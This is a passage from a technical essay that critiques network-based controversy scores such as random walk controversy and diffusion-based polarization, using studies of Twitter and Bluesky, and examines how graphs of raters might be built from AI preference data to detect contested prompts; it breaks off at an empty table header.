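Garimella and colleagues tested whether the scores respond to events, using 56 daily retweet graphs from the Venezuelan study that introduced the dipole moment. The dipole moment falls on the day in 2013 when news of President Chávez's death broke, and rises afterwards. The Venezuelan study's interpretation was that shared shock briefly united people before the parties began to fight over the coming election.

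The correlation with the dipole moment is 0.94 for RWC, 0.95 for embedding distance, 0.74 for edge betweenness and 0.54 for boundary connectivity. But the test treats the dipole moment as correct, even though that measure had just failed on the 20 hashtags. RWC is also so closely related to the dipole moment that the two would tend to agree even if both were wrong about how divided Venezuelans were. The drop on the day of the death is better evidence, because it matches an event the researchers knew about from other sources.

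The last test was closest to real use. The researchers computed RWC for 924 hashtags that trended between June and September 2015. Most scored around zero, which fits their impression that most trending topics aren't controversial. Among the hashtags that they say the system correctly identified as controversial are these three:

- #whosiburningblackchurches, about fires at predominantly Black churches in the US (0.33)
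- #communityshield, about an English football match (0.31)
- #nationalfriedchickenday, where meat lovers argued with vegetarians (0.39)

The football match shows that rival fans can form camps without disagreeing about anything that matters to a policymaker or an AI developer. A bigger problem is that two of the three scores are lower than the 0.34 and 0.35 of the networks labelled uncontroversial in the table, so no single threshold works for both tests.

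The researchers didn't label all 924 hashtags, so nobody knows how many controversial ones the score missed or how many it flagged wrongly. Wrong flags make up a larger share of all flags when controversy is rare. Suppose 5% of topics are controversial, and a score catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 topics, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so about two in three flags would be wrong. The 20-topic experiment couldn't reveal this problem because half of its topics were controversial.

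### What else they tried

Garimella and colleagues also reported methods that did not work well. They sorted the tweets on each topic into two clusters by the words used, expecting the two sides of a dispute to have different vocabularies. Any extra distance between the clusters on controversial topics was not statistically significant. Graphs of who mentioned whom were too sparse because the topics were short-lived. Conductance, which measures how many of a side's connections cross the cut, gave poor results, even when compared with the conductance of random cuts. Modularity was also a poor predictor. They also measured how long random walks take to get from each user to every other, which avoids cutting the graph, but the results were mixed.

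On this test, a simple measure that uses no graph worked at least as well as the graph-based scores. The researchers used a program to rate the emotional tone of each tweet from −4 to 4, then calculated the variance of the ratings for each topic. The variance was at least 2 for every controversial topic and at most 1.5 for every other topic. They note that such programs are unreliable outside English, so the method wouldn't work for a topic like #russia_march.

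Word content may have failed because of the particular method used to analyze it. Ortiz de Zarate and Feuerstein (2020), in *Vocabulary-based Method for Quantifying Controversy in Social Media*, used the retweet graph to find the two largest communities, then trained a classifier to tell their users apart by vocabulary. A score based on this classifier reached an AUC of 0.98 on 30 discussions.

### Other languages and platforms

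RWC's most favourable replication used the same 30 discussions, which took place between 2015 and 2019 in English, Spanish, Portuguese and French. Half were controversial. RWC reached an AUC of 0.935, but did poorly on the topics taken from the original experiment, for which Ortiz de Zarate and Feuerstein could recover no more than half of the tweets. Without those topics, the AUC rose to 0.99. Ortiz de Zarate and Feuerstein suspect that the missing tweets caused the poor results. If so, RWC could also work poorly on preference data, because most raters judge only a small share of the prompts. But missing tweets can't explain the failed rerun described above, which used the graphs released by the original researchers.

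An AUC of 0.99 overstates the evidence. The 15 controversial discussions cover only seven subjects, and five of the discussions are about the same Argentine president in different weeks. The researchers also checked their labels by drawing each network and looking for two well-separated groups, so a score that measures separation will naturally agree with those labels.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Controversial Subtopics on COVID-19 in Japan* (2021), Miyazaki, Uchiba and colleagues applied RWC to about 246 million tweets from February to August 2020. They gave each subtopic a monthly score and treated anything above 0.3 as controversial. The vaccine score rose from −0.07 in March to 0.80 in July, when drug companies were announcing results. The Tokyo Olympics score fell from 0.31 in March to 0.11 in April, after the organisers had postponed the Games.

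Other results were less convincing. The researchers had picked deaths from the virus as an example of an uncontroversial subtopic, but it passed the threshold in February and April, then fell to −0.46 in July. A travel subsidy they expected to be controversial peaked at 0.22, below the threshold. They explain these surprises by events in the news, but in a pandemic there is usually some event that would fit.

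In Miyazaki and colleagues' data, RWC responds to division rather than anger, which would be useful for finding contested prompts. When the government announced that it would send two cloth masks to every household, the plan drew heavy criticism and few people defended it, so it scored only 0.19. RWC therefore shouldn't flag a prompt merely because nearly every rater hates one of the responses. But they also warn that two separate clusters may not disagree with each other. For example, both might oppose the government, one because of a policy and the other because of a politician.

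In the Japanese study, the researchers also found almost no correlation (0.04) between RWC and how widely the tone of the tweets varied. Garimella and colleagues had found that both measures identified controversial topics, so the two should have been correlated if that were also true in Japan. At least one of them must have been measuring something else there, but the study has no independent labels to show which. In preliminary experiments, the researchers needed more than 800 users for robust scores.

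*Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues, 2025) built repost networks for ten topics and divided the users in two ways, one of which used a language model to read up to ten posts per user and classify the user as for, against or neutral. The adaptive E-I index between supporters and opponents ranged from 0.30 for diversity programmes to 0.95 for Israel and Palestine, roughly as one might expect. In the most polarized topics, the smaller side made up about 1% of users or less. METIS uses only the graph and splits it into two equal halves, so it would hide a group that small inside one of them.

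Then the researchers let an algorithm find up to five groups from the pattern of reposts. The average index between these groups was high for every topic that had more than one group, and the order made little sense. The Trump administration scored lowest, at 0.70, the Los Angeles wildfires scored 0.80, and artificial intelligence, on which 72% of users were neutral, scored highest, at 0.94. Many of the groups held the same opinion but didn't repost each other. This test used a different score from RWC, but RWC is also computed only from the graph and the groups, so it can't show whether separate groups disagree.

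Size is a problem for other scores too. In *Whose Polarization Is It?*, Stępień, Janik and colleagues (2026) tested whether a range of measures could detect divided opinions inside a small community in a larger network. When the community was a tenth or a fifth the size of the rest, every measure that used the network missed the division in more than 20% of trials. They didn't test RWC, but one of the measures used random walks. They left the Twitter controversy networks out of their real-world tests because, they argue, the community labels came from a closely related score, so using them to judge a random-walk measure would be circular.

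One improvement is to test whether a network has two groups at all. For trending topics on Twitter, *How Influencers and Multipliers Drive Polarization and Issue Alignment on Twitter/X* (2025) fits statistical models with one group and with two, and treats the topic as unpolarized if the one-group model gives a shorter description of the network. METIS can't return a single group. The Bluesky algorithm could, but it did so for only one topic in ten. This kind of test can reject a split that isn't in the data, but showing that people on the two sides of a real split disagree requires looking at what they said or how they voted.

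## Why do the scores find camps in random networks?

Salloum and colleagues tested controversy scores on graphs without camps. They randomly rewired the connections in retweet graphs, many from the 2019 Finnish parliamentary election. Then they split each rewired graph in two again and recomputed the score. Rewiring destroys any camps, so a score that measured only camps would fall to about zero.

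Shuffling the graph lowered the score for #leadersdebate from 0.57 to 0.27, nearly half its original value, but raised the score for #translaw from 0.68 to 0.74. Finns may well have disagreed about the trans law, but its higher raw score is not evidence that they did, because shuffled versions of the same graph score even higher.

Shuffled versions of graphs in which the average user had fewer than four connections scored about 0.45 on average. The graphs in the original 20-hashtag experiment were similarly sparse. All eight scores that Salloum and colleagues examined gave high values for random graphs with realistic densities and degrees.

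### Why a random graph has a good cut

METIS looks for the division that cuts the fewest edges. Twenty people can be split into equal halves in 92,378 ways. A random split would cut about 53% of the edges on average, but with so many possible splits, some will cut far fewer by chance. *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection* states that "all clustering procedures will find clusters even when applied to random data."

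Dembo, Montanari and Sen (2015), in *Extremal Cuts of Sparse Random Graphs*, proved how good the best cut is. Take a random graph with n vertices and a large average degree d. The best division into equal halves cuts about

n (d/4 − 0.763 √(d/4))

edges. The graph has nd/2 edges in total, so the share that crosses is about

1/2 − 0.763/√d

With an average degree of 100, the best cut crosses about 42% of the edges, which gives an E-I index of 0.15. With an average degree of 16, it crosses about 31%, and the index is 0.38. This share doesn't depend on the number of vertices, so doubling the number of users in a study without giving each of them more connections doesn't get rid of the problem.

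The formula is accurate only for large d, and the problem is even worse in sparse graphs. Percus, Istrate and colleagues (2008) note in *The Peculiar Phase Structure of Random Graph Bisection* that when the average degree is below about 1.39, a large random graph can almost always be halved without cutting any edges, because its disconnected pieces can be sorted into two groups of equal size.

In *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity*, Zhang and Moore (2014) searched for a good division into two groups in a random graph with 5,000 vertices and an average degree of 3. They found one with a modularity of 0.391, where the maximum for two groups is 0.5. If the two groups have equal total degree, 11% of the edges cross between them, and the E-I index is 0.78.

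### Hubs, small graphs and unequal sides

Hubs make it easier to split a network into two sides with few edges between them. Suppose 200 people each retweet one of two comedians, chosen by coin toss. The graph consists of two stars with no edges between them, so RWC, computed with one hub per side, is 1 even though nobody disagrees. Real retweet graphs contain many users with a single connection, usually to someone popular. The partitioning program can put almost all of these users on the same side as the person they retweeted, so their edges rarely cross between sides. If shuffling the edges keeps everyone's degree, these users still have a single connection, which preserves much of the score.

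In small graphs, walks that start at a hub also inflate RWC. Suppose a share h of the people on each side are hubs, and walks that start elsewhere are equally likely to end on either side. A walk then stays on its own side with probability h + (1 − h)/2, and RWC equals h. Ten hubs per side therefore add 0.2 to RWC when each side has 50 people, but only 0.002 when each side has 5,000.

Preti and colleagues measured the bias of the scores without a partitioning program. They generated random graphs of 10,000 vertices and assigned each vertex to a side at random, so the sides were unrelated to the edges. The scores share a scale with a maximum of 1, and every average below should be zero.

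| Score | Degree 3, equal sides | Degree 3, 90:10 | Degree 9, equal sides | Degree 9, 90:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWC | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Adaptive RWC | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Edge betweenness | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Boundary connectivity | −0.19 | 0.26 | −0.57 | 0.34 |
| Dipole moment | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| E-I index | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Adaptive E-I index | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
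| Modularity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Edge betweenness and the dipole moment depend strongly on density. The E-I index and boundary connectivity depend on the relative sizes of the sides, and boundary connectivity changes sign. RWC's bias is smaller and steadier, but larger than the hub formula predicts for 10 hubs among 10,000 people, probably because its walks keep restarting at random points on their own side. Any restart can land directly on a hub, and few walks reach such rare hubs any other way.

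### Subtracting what chance would produce

Salloum and colleagues propose comparing each graph's score with the scores of shuffled versions of that graph. They tried three null models. The loosest keeps the number of edges and places them at random. A stricter one also keeps each user's degree, or number of edges, which is like cutting every edge in the middle and joining the loose ends at random. The strictest also keeps the number of edges between users of each pair of degrees. If the real graph has 300 edges between users of degree 1 and users of degree 50, so does every shuffled version.

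They generated 500 shuffled graphs for each real one and partitioned every one of them afresh. This matters because the original sides would usually be a poor cut of a shuffled graph, and the comparison would miss the luck that partitioning exploits. If S is the score of the real graph, the simpler correction is

corrected score = S − average score of the shuffled graphs

The other correction also divides the result by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores, which gives a z-score. Subtraction alone lowers the score for #leadersdebate from 0.57 to 0.30 and the score for #translaw from 0.68 to −0.06, which reverses the order of the two topics.

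A small example shows how both corrections work. Six people form a ring, each connected to the two beside them. The best split into two equal groups cuts two of the six edges, which gives an E-I index of 0.33. If everyone must keep two connections, there are 70 possible graphs. Sixty are rings with the people in different orders, and ten are pairs of separate triangles. Each ring scores 0.33 and each pair of triangles scores 1, so the average is 0.43. Subtracting that average gives corrected scores of −0.10 for the ring and 0.57 for the triangles.

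Salloum and colleagues compared the corrected and uncorrected scores on 203 networks labelled as polarized or not. They measured performance by the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect ranking. Before correction, the eight scores had Gini values from 0.20 to 0.53. RWC had a Gini of 0.34, or an AUC of 0.67. This is much lower than in the small experiments that made it popular.

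Salloum and colleagues report that correction improved performance by 38% to 220%, and that most of the corrected scores beat the best uncorrected one. Even the smallest of those gains would raise RWC from 0.34 to about 0.47. They conclude that correcting a score matters more than which score is used. Their later paper, *Anatomy of Elite and Mass Polarization in Social Networks* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2024), reports that the adaptive E-I index did best.

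This is the largest labelled test of the scores so far, and it is good evidence that chance structure was hiding real differences between topics. But its 203 networks are less varied than one might expect, because the 183 that Preti and colleagues later reused all come from one Finnish election, and 150 of those cover a single hashtag each.

*How Many Tweets Do We Need?* (2022), a study of polarized topics on Japanese Twitter, applies the correction to the adaptive E-I index. It uses 50 shuffled graphs per topic instead of 500 and keeps degree pairs fixed. Since the null model determines how much is subtracted, corrected scores from different studies aren't directly comparable.

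### Where the correction can mislead

Choosing a null model also means deciding what counts as chance. If camps form around a few famous people, their popularity is arguably part of the division, and a null model that fixes degrees removes some of that division. None of the three null models keeps the tendency of two people with a mutual friend to know each other, so ordinary friendship groups can score higher than all three even when there is no dispute.

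Subtracting the baseline also lowers the highest possible score. The shuffled graphs for #translaw scored 0.74, so its corrected score could not exceed 0.26, however divided its users were. A dense graph with a low baseline can get a much higher corrected score. A low corrected score in a sparse graph can therefore mean either that there are no camps or that the graph has too few edges to reveal them.

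Dividing by the standard deviation gives a z-score, which is easy to misread as a significance level. *Community detection in networks* (2016) warns against this for modularity, because the scores of random graphs don't follow a normal distribution. In the ring example, the standard deviation is 0.23 and a pair of triangles has a z-score of about 2.4. Under a normal distribution, a score that high would occur less than 1% of the time, but 10 of the 70 graphs (14%) have it. It is safer to count how many shuffled graphs score at least as high as the real one.

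Zhang and Moore raise a more basic objection. They compared their random graph with one of the same size and average degree that did have two camps, with about 17% of its edges running between them. Dividing this second graph into its true camps gave a modularity of 0.333, lower than the 0.391 they had found in the random graph. An algorithm can find a higher-scoring but less accurate division of the second graph, with a modularity about the same as the random graph's. Subtracting the random graph's score from that one leaves almost nothing, even though the camps are real and other methods can find them easily.

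Some camps are beyond the reach of any method that sees only the edges. For two equal camps in a large random graph, Zhang and Moore give the limit as a ratio, the rate of connection between camps divided by the rate within them:

critical ratio = (√d − 1) / (√d + 1)

Above this ratio, no algorithm can reliably tell the graph from one without camps. At an average degree of 3, the critical ratio is 0.27, so camps become undetectable once more than 21% of edges cross between them, even though people may still have nearly four-fifths of their contacts inside their own camp. At an average degree of 20, camps remain detectable until about 39% of edges cross. For a graph of raters, adding connections per rater would therefore improve detection more than using a more sophisticated score.

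### A score that starts from zero

Preti and colleagues object to correcting scores after they are computed. They argue that different null models give conflicting baselines, that running hundreds of shuffles takes a lot of computation, and that it's unclear whether the sides should stay fixed when the graph is shuffled. Salloum and colleagues had already resolved the last issue in their own procedure by partitioning every shuffled graph again, but the other two objections still apply.

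They also tried the correction on artificial graphs where they thought the right answer was obvious. One was a ring of 5,000 people, with each side occupying half of the ring. Only two edges connect the sides, so they expected a score near the maximum, but the correction lowered several scores.

Whether this result counts against the correction depends on how the sides were chosen. If they are known in advance, for instance from party membership, they would be very unlikely to line up so neatly around the ring by chance, so a high score is right. If an algorithm chose them, the neat arrangement is not evidence of a real division, because any ring can be cut in two places. Salloum and colleagues' procedure handles the second case, but Preti and colleagues judged it by the first.

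Preti and colleagues trace RWC's bias to the walks that start at hubs. Leaving those walks out brings the average score on random graphs to zero, but it also brings the adaptive version of RWC to zero on the half-and-half ring, where it should be close to 1. Nobody has a principled way to decide how many people count as hubs, either, so they build a score that doesn't use hubs.

Their score, Diffusion-based Structural Polarization (DSP), treats everyone as a possible source of information:

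1. Start a random walk at one person, w, and let it jump back to w from time to time. Record how much of its time it spends at each other person, ignoring the time at w, and scale these shares to add up to 1. Do this for every w.
2. For each person v, add up the shares that v receives from walks that started on v's own side, and divide by the total from all walks. Call the result h(v), v's exposure to their own side.
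3. Subtract the proportion of all the other people who are on v's side.
4. Average the results within each side, then average the two sides.

For sides X and Y with n people in total, this amounts to

DSP = ½ [ average over v in X of (h(v) − (|X| − 1)/(n − 1)) + average over v in Y of (h(v) − (|Y| − 1)/(n − 1)) ]

where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of people on each side. The published formula is longer, but it reduces to this one because a person's exposures to the two sides add up to 1.

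DSP is highest when nobody hears from the other side. Every h(v) is then 1, and the score is n/(2(n − 1)), or just over 0.5. If everyone hears only from the other side, the score is just above −0.5. When everyone is connected to everyone else, each person's exposure equals their side's share of the other people, so DSP is 0 for any sizes of X and Y, while RWC is positive.

On any fixed graph, DSP averages zero if people are assigned to sides at random, keeping the sizes |X| and |Y|. If a person v lands in X, each other person is also in X with probability (|X| − 1)/(n − 1), so this is also the average share of v's exposure that comes from X. Step 3 subtracts exactly this number, which makes the expected result zero. Preti and colleagues state the guarantee for random graphs, but the proof doesn't depend on how the edges are arranged. It holds even for a graph with enormous hubs or two real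 camps, as long as the sides are assigned without regard to the graph.

### What happens when the sides come from the graph

METIS assigns people to sides by looking at who is connected to whom, so the guarantee doesn't cover its output. The ring of six shows how it fails. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each walk take only one step, so that people hear only from their two neighbours. There are ten ways to divide the ring into two groups of three:

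| Division of the ring | Number of ways | Average exposure to own side | DSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in a row on each side | 3 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Mixed | 6 | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| Sides alternate around the ring | 1 | 0 | −0.40 |

DSP averages exactly zero over all ten divisions. But a program that minimizes crossing edges always returns one of the three divisions in the first row, so DSP is always 0.27, out of a maximum of 0.6 for six people. The ring has no camps. The positive score comes from the division chosen in the second stage, and a more careful design of the third stage can't undo that choice.

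The same thing happens in large graphs. In Preti and colleagues' table, the adaptive E-I index and modularity also average zero when the sides are random. But when Zhang and Moore used a search to divide a random graph with the same average degree of 3, modularity was 0.391. Modularity is therefore unbiased when the sides are random, but badly biased in the usual procedure. DSP differs from modularity in many details, but it has no protection against this problem.

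When Preti and colleagues tested DSP on the 183 Finnish networks, they too let algorithms choose the sides, using METIS and an older method called Kernighan–Lin. DSP reached an AUC of 0.68, which they describe as close to RWC's result. They say they aimed only to show that DSP does no worse than RWC. In Salloum and colleagues' test on 203 networks, uncorrected RWC had an AUC of 0.67, and most of their corrected scores had an AUC above 0.76. The two sets of networks aren't identical, but nothing here suggests that a score with a better theoretical foundation finds contested topics more often.

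When DSP's walks were set to jump back to their start much more often, its AUC on the same networks was 0.64. DSP also needs a separate walk calculation for every person in the graph. Preti and colleagues found that a random sample of at least 20% of people gives a good approximation, and they recommend 40% for stable results.

DSP scores are easier to interpret when the sides come from outside the graph. Preti and colleagues applied DSP to the US Congress, using party membership as the sides. They built one set of graphs by linking legislators who had co-sponsored bills, and another by linking those who had voted the same way. The co-sponsorship scores stayed below 0.16 in every session they studied but tended to rise over the years, in line with earlier research. In the House, the two kinds of graph produced similar trends, with a correlation of 0.73. A score of zero here is what one would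 expect if party had nothing to do with who works together.

The adaptive E-I index does well in tests from both sides of this dispute. It was the best score in Salloum and colleagues' test. In Preti and colleagues' experiments, it was the only score besides DSP that both stayed at zero with random sides and matched DSP on their artificial graphs with unequal sides. In the Finnish networks with the highest DSP, random graphs with the same degrees and the same tendency to connect within sides had nearly the same DSP as the real ones. So when division is strong, counting edges captures most of what the walks measure. An analyst could start with the simpler score and focus on how the sides are identified.

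### Choosing the sides on separate evidence

Statisticians call using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it double dipping. Ancell, Witten and Kessler (2025) study this problem for groups found in a single graph in *Post-selection inference with a single realization of a network*. They simulated 5,000 networks and calculated confidence intervals for how densely connected an estimated group was. The ordinary intervals, which don't adjust for how the group was chosen, contained the true value less often than they should have.

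One solution is to make two versions of the graph. When the edges are counts, such as the number of retweets between two people, the analyst assigns each retweet at random to one of the two versions. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, the two versions are statistically independent. The analyst then finds groups in the first version and measures their separation in the second. Groups that look separate in the first version only by chance should not be expected to look separate in the second.

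Edges that are either present or absent can't be divided this cleanly. Ancell and colleagues instead add noise by flipping each pair of people, from connected to unconnected or the reverse, with a fixed probability. They find the groups in the noisy version and run the test on the original, with a correction for the overlap. This would be hard to apply to retweets. The smaller #beefban graph has 1,610 users and 1,978 edges, so flipping 1% of pairs would add about 13,000 false edges. The proofs also assume dense graphs, and Ancell and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in practice are not dense.

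Another option is to let the partitioning step return a single group. Salloum and colleagues (2024) do this with a kind of description-length test that others have used on trending Twitter topics. A purely random network then scores zero because it is never divided. Zhang and Moore check whether many good divisions of a network agree with each other. A random graph has many equally good divisions with little in common, while real camps reappear across divisions. Their method recovered the two halves of the karate club perfectly, where RWC had missed the split. It also found a single group in random graphs where two popular algorithms found more groups as the graphs grew.

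These methods deal with false camps better than a correction applied at the end, but they assume that edges form independently once the groups are known. Agreements between raters don't form independently, because if A and B both agree with C about which of two responses is better, A and B must agree with each other. A single prompt can therefore create a cluster of edges at once, so a null model for raters has to shuffle votes instead of edges.

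Preference data have one advantage over a retweet graph, which is that the same raters judge many prompts. An analyst can find the sides from one set of prompts and build the graph to be scored from another. If raters answer every prompt independently at random, the sides from the first set carry no information about the second, and DSP's guarantee applies again. A positive score on the second set could still reflect a difference other than the sides' views, such as how carefully they read.

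## How would one build a graph of raters from preference data?

Retweets connect Twitter users directly, but raters seldom have any contact with each other, so an analyst has to infer the edges from their votes. Making each rater of a single prompt a vertex and joining those who chose the same response doesn't work, because the resulting graph contains no information beyond the vote count.

### Why one comparison is not enough

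Suppose ten raters compare responses A and B, and seven choose A while three choose B. If an edge joins each pair of raters who agree, the A voters have 21 edges among themselves, the B voters have three, and no edge joins the two groups. Each group is a clique, meaning a set of vertices that all have edges to each other. Any split vote between two responses gives two cliques with no edges between them.

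If a graph links raters who chose the same response to a single prompt, its controversy score depends only on how the votes split, because controversy scores don't depend on which rater is which. Suppose 100 raters choose by tossing coins and 50 happen to land on each side. The graph then consists of two cliques of 50, just as it would if the raters belonged to two firm camps of 50. With the cliques as the two sides, the random walk controversy (RWC) score is 1, the maximum, in both cases, because no walk can leave the clique where it starts.

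METIS changes the numbers but adds no information. It keeps the halves nearly equal, so for the 7-3 vote it moves two A voters to the B side and cuts 10 of the 24 edges. The E-I index is then 0.17 instead of 1 only because the vote wasn't 5-5. Adding negative edges between raters who chose differently doesn't help, since the vote count determines those too.

Network researchers often clean a graph by keeping only its largest connected part, as Akoglu (2014) did in *Quantifying Political Polarity Based on Bipartite Opinion Networks* when generating artificial graphs of people's opinions. This may remove only a few stray users from a Twitter graph, but on a 60-40 vote it removes all 40 raters who chose the less popular response. METIS must then split the remaining clique of 60 in half, which cuts 900 of its 1,770 edges. The E-I index falls from 1 to −0.02, making the prompt look uncontroversial.

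### Pooling comparisons

A graph of raters becomes informative when the same people judge several comparisons, because an analyst can then see whether they keep siding with each other. Make a table with a row for each rater and a column for each comparison. Enter 1 if the rater chose the first response, −1 if they chose the second, and 0 if they didn't judge the comparison. Writing B_ic for rater i's entry on comparison c, the weight of the edge between raters i and j is

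w_ij = sum over all comparisons c of B_ic × B_jc

This is the number of times the two raters agreed minus the number of times they disagreed. The order of the responses doesn't matter, because swapping them changes both raters' signs.

In *Community detection in bipartite signed networks is highly dependent on parameter choice*, Candellone, van Kesteren and colleagues (2024) used this construction to connect users of Menéame, a Spanish news site, who vote on the same stories. They did the same for members of the US House of Representatives who vote on the same bills.

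The weight doesn't show how many comparisons two raters shared. Two raters who agreed on 2 of 3 comparisons get a weight of 1, and so do two who agreed on 16 of 31. A weight of 0 may mean that two raters agreed and disagreed equally often, or that they never judged the same comparison. Using the rate of agreement instead gives a perfect score to any two raters who agreed on the only comparison they shared.

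A more careful rule is to draw an edge only when the evidence is clear. *Unpacking polarization* (2023) uses such a rule for a newspaper's comment forum and for Birdwatch, a programme in which Twitter users rated each other's notes. It treats the probability that two users agree as unknown and updates it with each interaction. The pair gets a positive edge if the expected probability is above 0.6 with high certainty, a negative edge if it is below 0.4 with high certainty, and otherwise no edge. The certainty requirement is needed because a few chance agreements can push the expected probability above 0.6. If all probabilities start out equally likely, three agreements out of three raise the expected value to 0.8, but two users who rate by coin toss would agree all three times with probability one in eight.

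Survey researchers have an easier task because most respondents answer the same questions. In *Identifying opinion-based groups from survey data*, MacCarron, Maher and Quayle (2020) joined respondents whose answers agreed beyond a threshold. In data from the American National Election Studies, their method identified polarization along political attitudes.

The analyst must also decide which comparisons to pool. A graph built from comparisons on one topic, such as assisted dying, is closest to a conversation graph, and its camps are easiest to interpret. But if 5% of a dataset concerns that topic, using only those comparisons discards 95% of the evidence about each pair of raters.

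Pooling the whole dataset uses all the evidence but combines separate disputes. Suppose there are k equally common topics, each of which splits the raters into two equal camps that always disagree, and a rater's camp on one topic is unrelated to their camp on any other. Two raters on the same side of the first topic always agree about it and agree on half of the remaining topics on average, so their overall agreement rate is 1/2 + 1/(2k). For raters on opposite sides, the rate is 1/2 − 1/(2k). If the graph uses these rates as edge weights and the analyst divides it along the first topic, the E-I index is 1/k. The index is therefore 1 for one topic, 0.5 for two and 0.1 for ten, although the raters are completely divided on every topic.

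The largest division in a pooled graph may also have little to do with values. Zhang and colleagues, who released the individual MultiPref and HelpSteer2 votes, found that response length contributed to 38% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Differences over whether the model should comply or refuse contributed to only 5% and 4%. A graph of all the comparisons might therefore separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones, and do little to identify the prompts that worry a developer most.

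### Keeping the responses in the graph

One can build a signed bipartite graph, which has one set of vertices for raters and another for responses. A positive edge connects each rater to the response they chose, and a negative edge connects them to the one they rejected. This keeps the record of what raters agreed about, which is lost if raters are connected directly to each other.

Akoglu built such graphs from people and the subjects they had opinions on. Akoglu's algorithm gives each person a probability of being liberal and each subject a probability of being favoured by liberals. A positive edge makes the two likely to match, and a negative edge makes them likely to differ. The algorithm repeatedly updates each vertex's probability using those of its neighbours until the values settle. If every probability starts at one half, the updates leave it there, so an analyst has to start at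 least one vertex above or below one half.

Akoglu's method placed every senator and 99% of representatives in the right party using votes from the 2009–10 US Congress, where members had voted on about 90% of the bills. In artificial graphs where most people and subjects had only a few edges, the method classified 78% of them correctly on average, compared with 99% where they had around 100. The accuracy of an adapted version of spectral clustering, a standard method, fell from nearly 100% to 51%, which is no better than guessing. MultiPref falls between these cases because its raters judged about 225 comparisons each, but each comparison has only four votes.

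Preference data have one advantage over likes because a rater who picks one of two responses always rejects the other. On Menéame, by contrast, positive votes outnumber negative ones by about eight to one. Candellone and colleagues found that negative votes identified communities better than positive ones.

Comparisons with more than two responses need different weights. Suppose there are four responses, and the analyst gives the chosen one +1 and each rejected one −1. Two raters who choose different responses disagree about those two but both reject the other two, so the products of their weights add up to 0 and the raters appear neutral. If each rejected response gets −1/3 instead, a shared choice adds 4/3 to the edge between two raters, and different choices subtract 4/9. Raters who choose at random match a quarter of the time, so their average is 0.

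RWC can't use negative edges, because a random walk has no obvious way to follow an edge that represents disagreement. To compute RWC, an analyst would have to convert the two-sided graph back into a graph of raters and keep only the positive edges.

Finding camps in such data is also unreliable. Candellone and colleagues generated artificial voters, with and without camps, and tested two algorithms, SPONGE and community-spinglass, on graphs of who agreed with whom. Both did well when the voters and the items they voted on were polarized. But when the voters' views formed a single cluster in the middle, the items came from two opposite extremes, and nearly everyone voted on nearly everything, both algorithms divided the voters into groups that didn't exist. This is probably because small differences between moderate voters determine which extreme they prefer.

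The same could happen with Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They instructed a language model to write responses that "represent diverse values", since ordinary sampling produced responses too similar to reveal what people prefer. This makes disagreement easier to observe, but it also recreates the conditions in which the algorithms found camps that did not exist, particularly since most participants in the accompanying survey had views near the middle.

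On the real House votes, both algorithms recovered the political parties over a wide range of settings. On Menéame, where nobody knows the true groups, their results conflicted. One algorithm found groups of about 7,100 and 4,500 users, but most of each fell within a single group of 10,629 that the other algorithm found. An analyst of preference data would not know the true groups either.

### How many comparisons do two raters share?

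All of these constructions depend on raters judging the same comparisons. Suppose a dataset has M comparisons, with r raters on each, chosen at random from a pool of N. Each comparison brings together r(r − 1)/2 pairs of raters, and the pool contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The average number of comparisons that a pair shares is therefore

shared comparisons = M r(r − 1) / (N(N − 1))

With 10,000 comparisons, four raters on each and a pool of 200 raters, two raters share about three comparisons on average. If two raters actually agree half the time, the standard error of their observed agreement rate is 0.5/√3, or 0.29, and a quarter of such pairs will appear to agree always or never.

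Collecting more votes on each of fewer comparisons would increase the overlap between raters. If V is the total number of votes, M × r, the formula becomes V(r − 1) / (N(N − 1)), so for a fixed number of votes and raters, overlap grows in proportion to r − 1. If the developer in the example collected the same 40,000 votes as 20 on each of 2,000 comparisons, a pair of raters would share 19 comparisons on average and the standard error would fall to 0.11. If all 200 raters judged the same 200 comparisons, it would be 0.035. But the reward model would then train on far fewer prompts.

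Using fewer raters also increases the overlap between them. If 50 people cast the same 40,000 votes, four to a comparison, each pair of raters would share an average of 49 comparisons. But each person would have to judge 800 comparisons, and a small pool is more likely to miss a minority camp altogether.

Two raters share about 3 comparisons on average however the developer assigns the work, but the assignment determines which pairs overlap. If a platform sends every batch to a fixed team of four, the 200 raters form 50 teams, whose members share 200 comparisons with each other and none with anyone else. METIS can then put 25 teams on each side without cutting an edge, and the E-I index is 1 even if everyone votes at random. Language can have the same effect. French and Italian raters who never see the same text have no edges between them, so a program that treats missing edges as distance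 will report two perfectly separated camps.

A graph of raters can reveal camps even when the agreement between any two raters is a noisy signal. Suppose 200 raters form two equal camps, and each pair of raters has three comparisons in common. The camps prefer different responses in every comparison, and each rater chooses their own camp's preference 72% of the time. Raters in the same camp then agree on about 60% of comparisons, and raters in opposite camps on about 40%. If an edge joins two raters who agreed on at least two of their three comparisons, about 65% of same-camp pairs and 35% of opposite-camp pairs get an edge. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.54, well below the limit of 0.82 that Zhang and Moore's formula gives for a graph with about 99 edges per rater, so an algorithm should be able to find the camps.

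Now suppose that only one comparison in ten divides the camps, and raters choose at random on the rest. The agreement rates become 51% and 49%, and the ratio rises to 0.94, beyond the limit. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that edges form independently, and agreements don't. They suggest that the share of divisive comparisons matters as much as the amount of overlap.

### The overlap in real datasets

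The formula's results vary widely across existing datasets. The standard errors in this table assume that each pair of raters has a true agreement rate of 50%, and the table omits them for datasets where most pairs have no rated items in common.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters on each | Raters in the pool | Shared by an average pair | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
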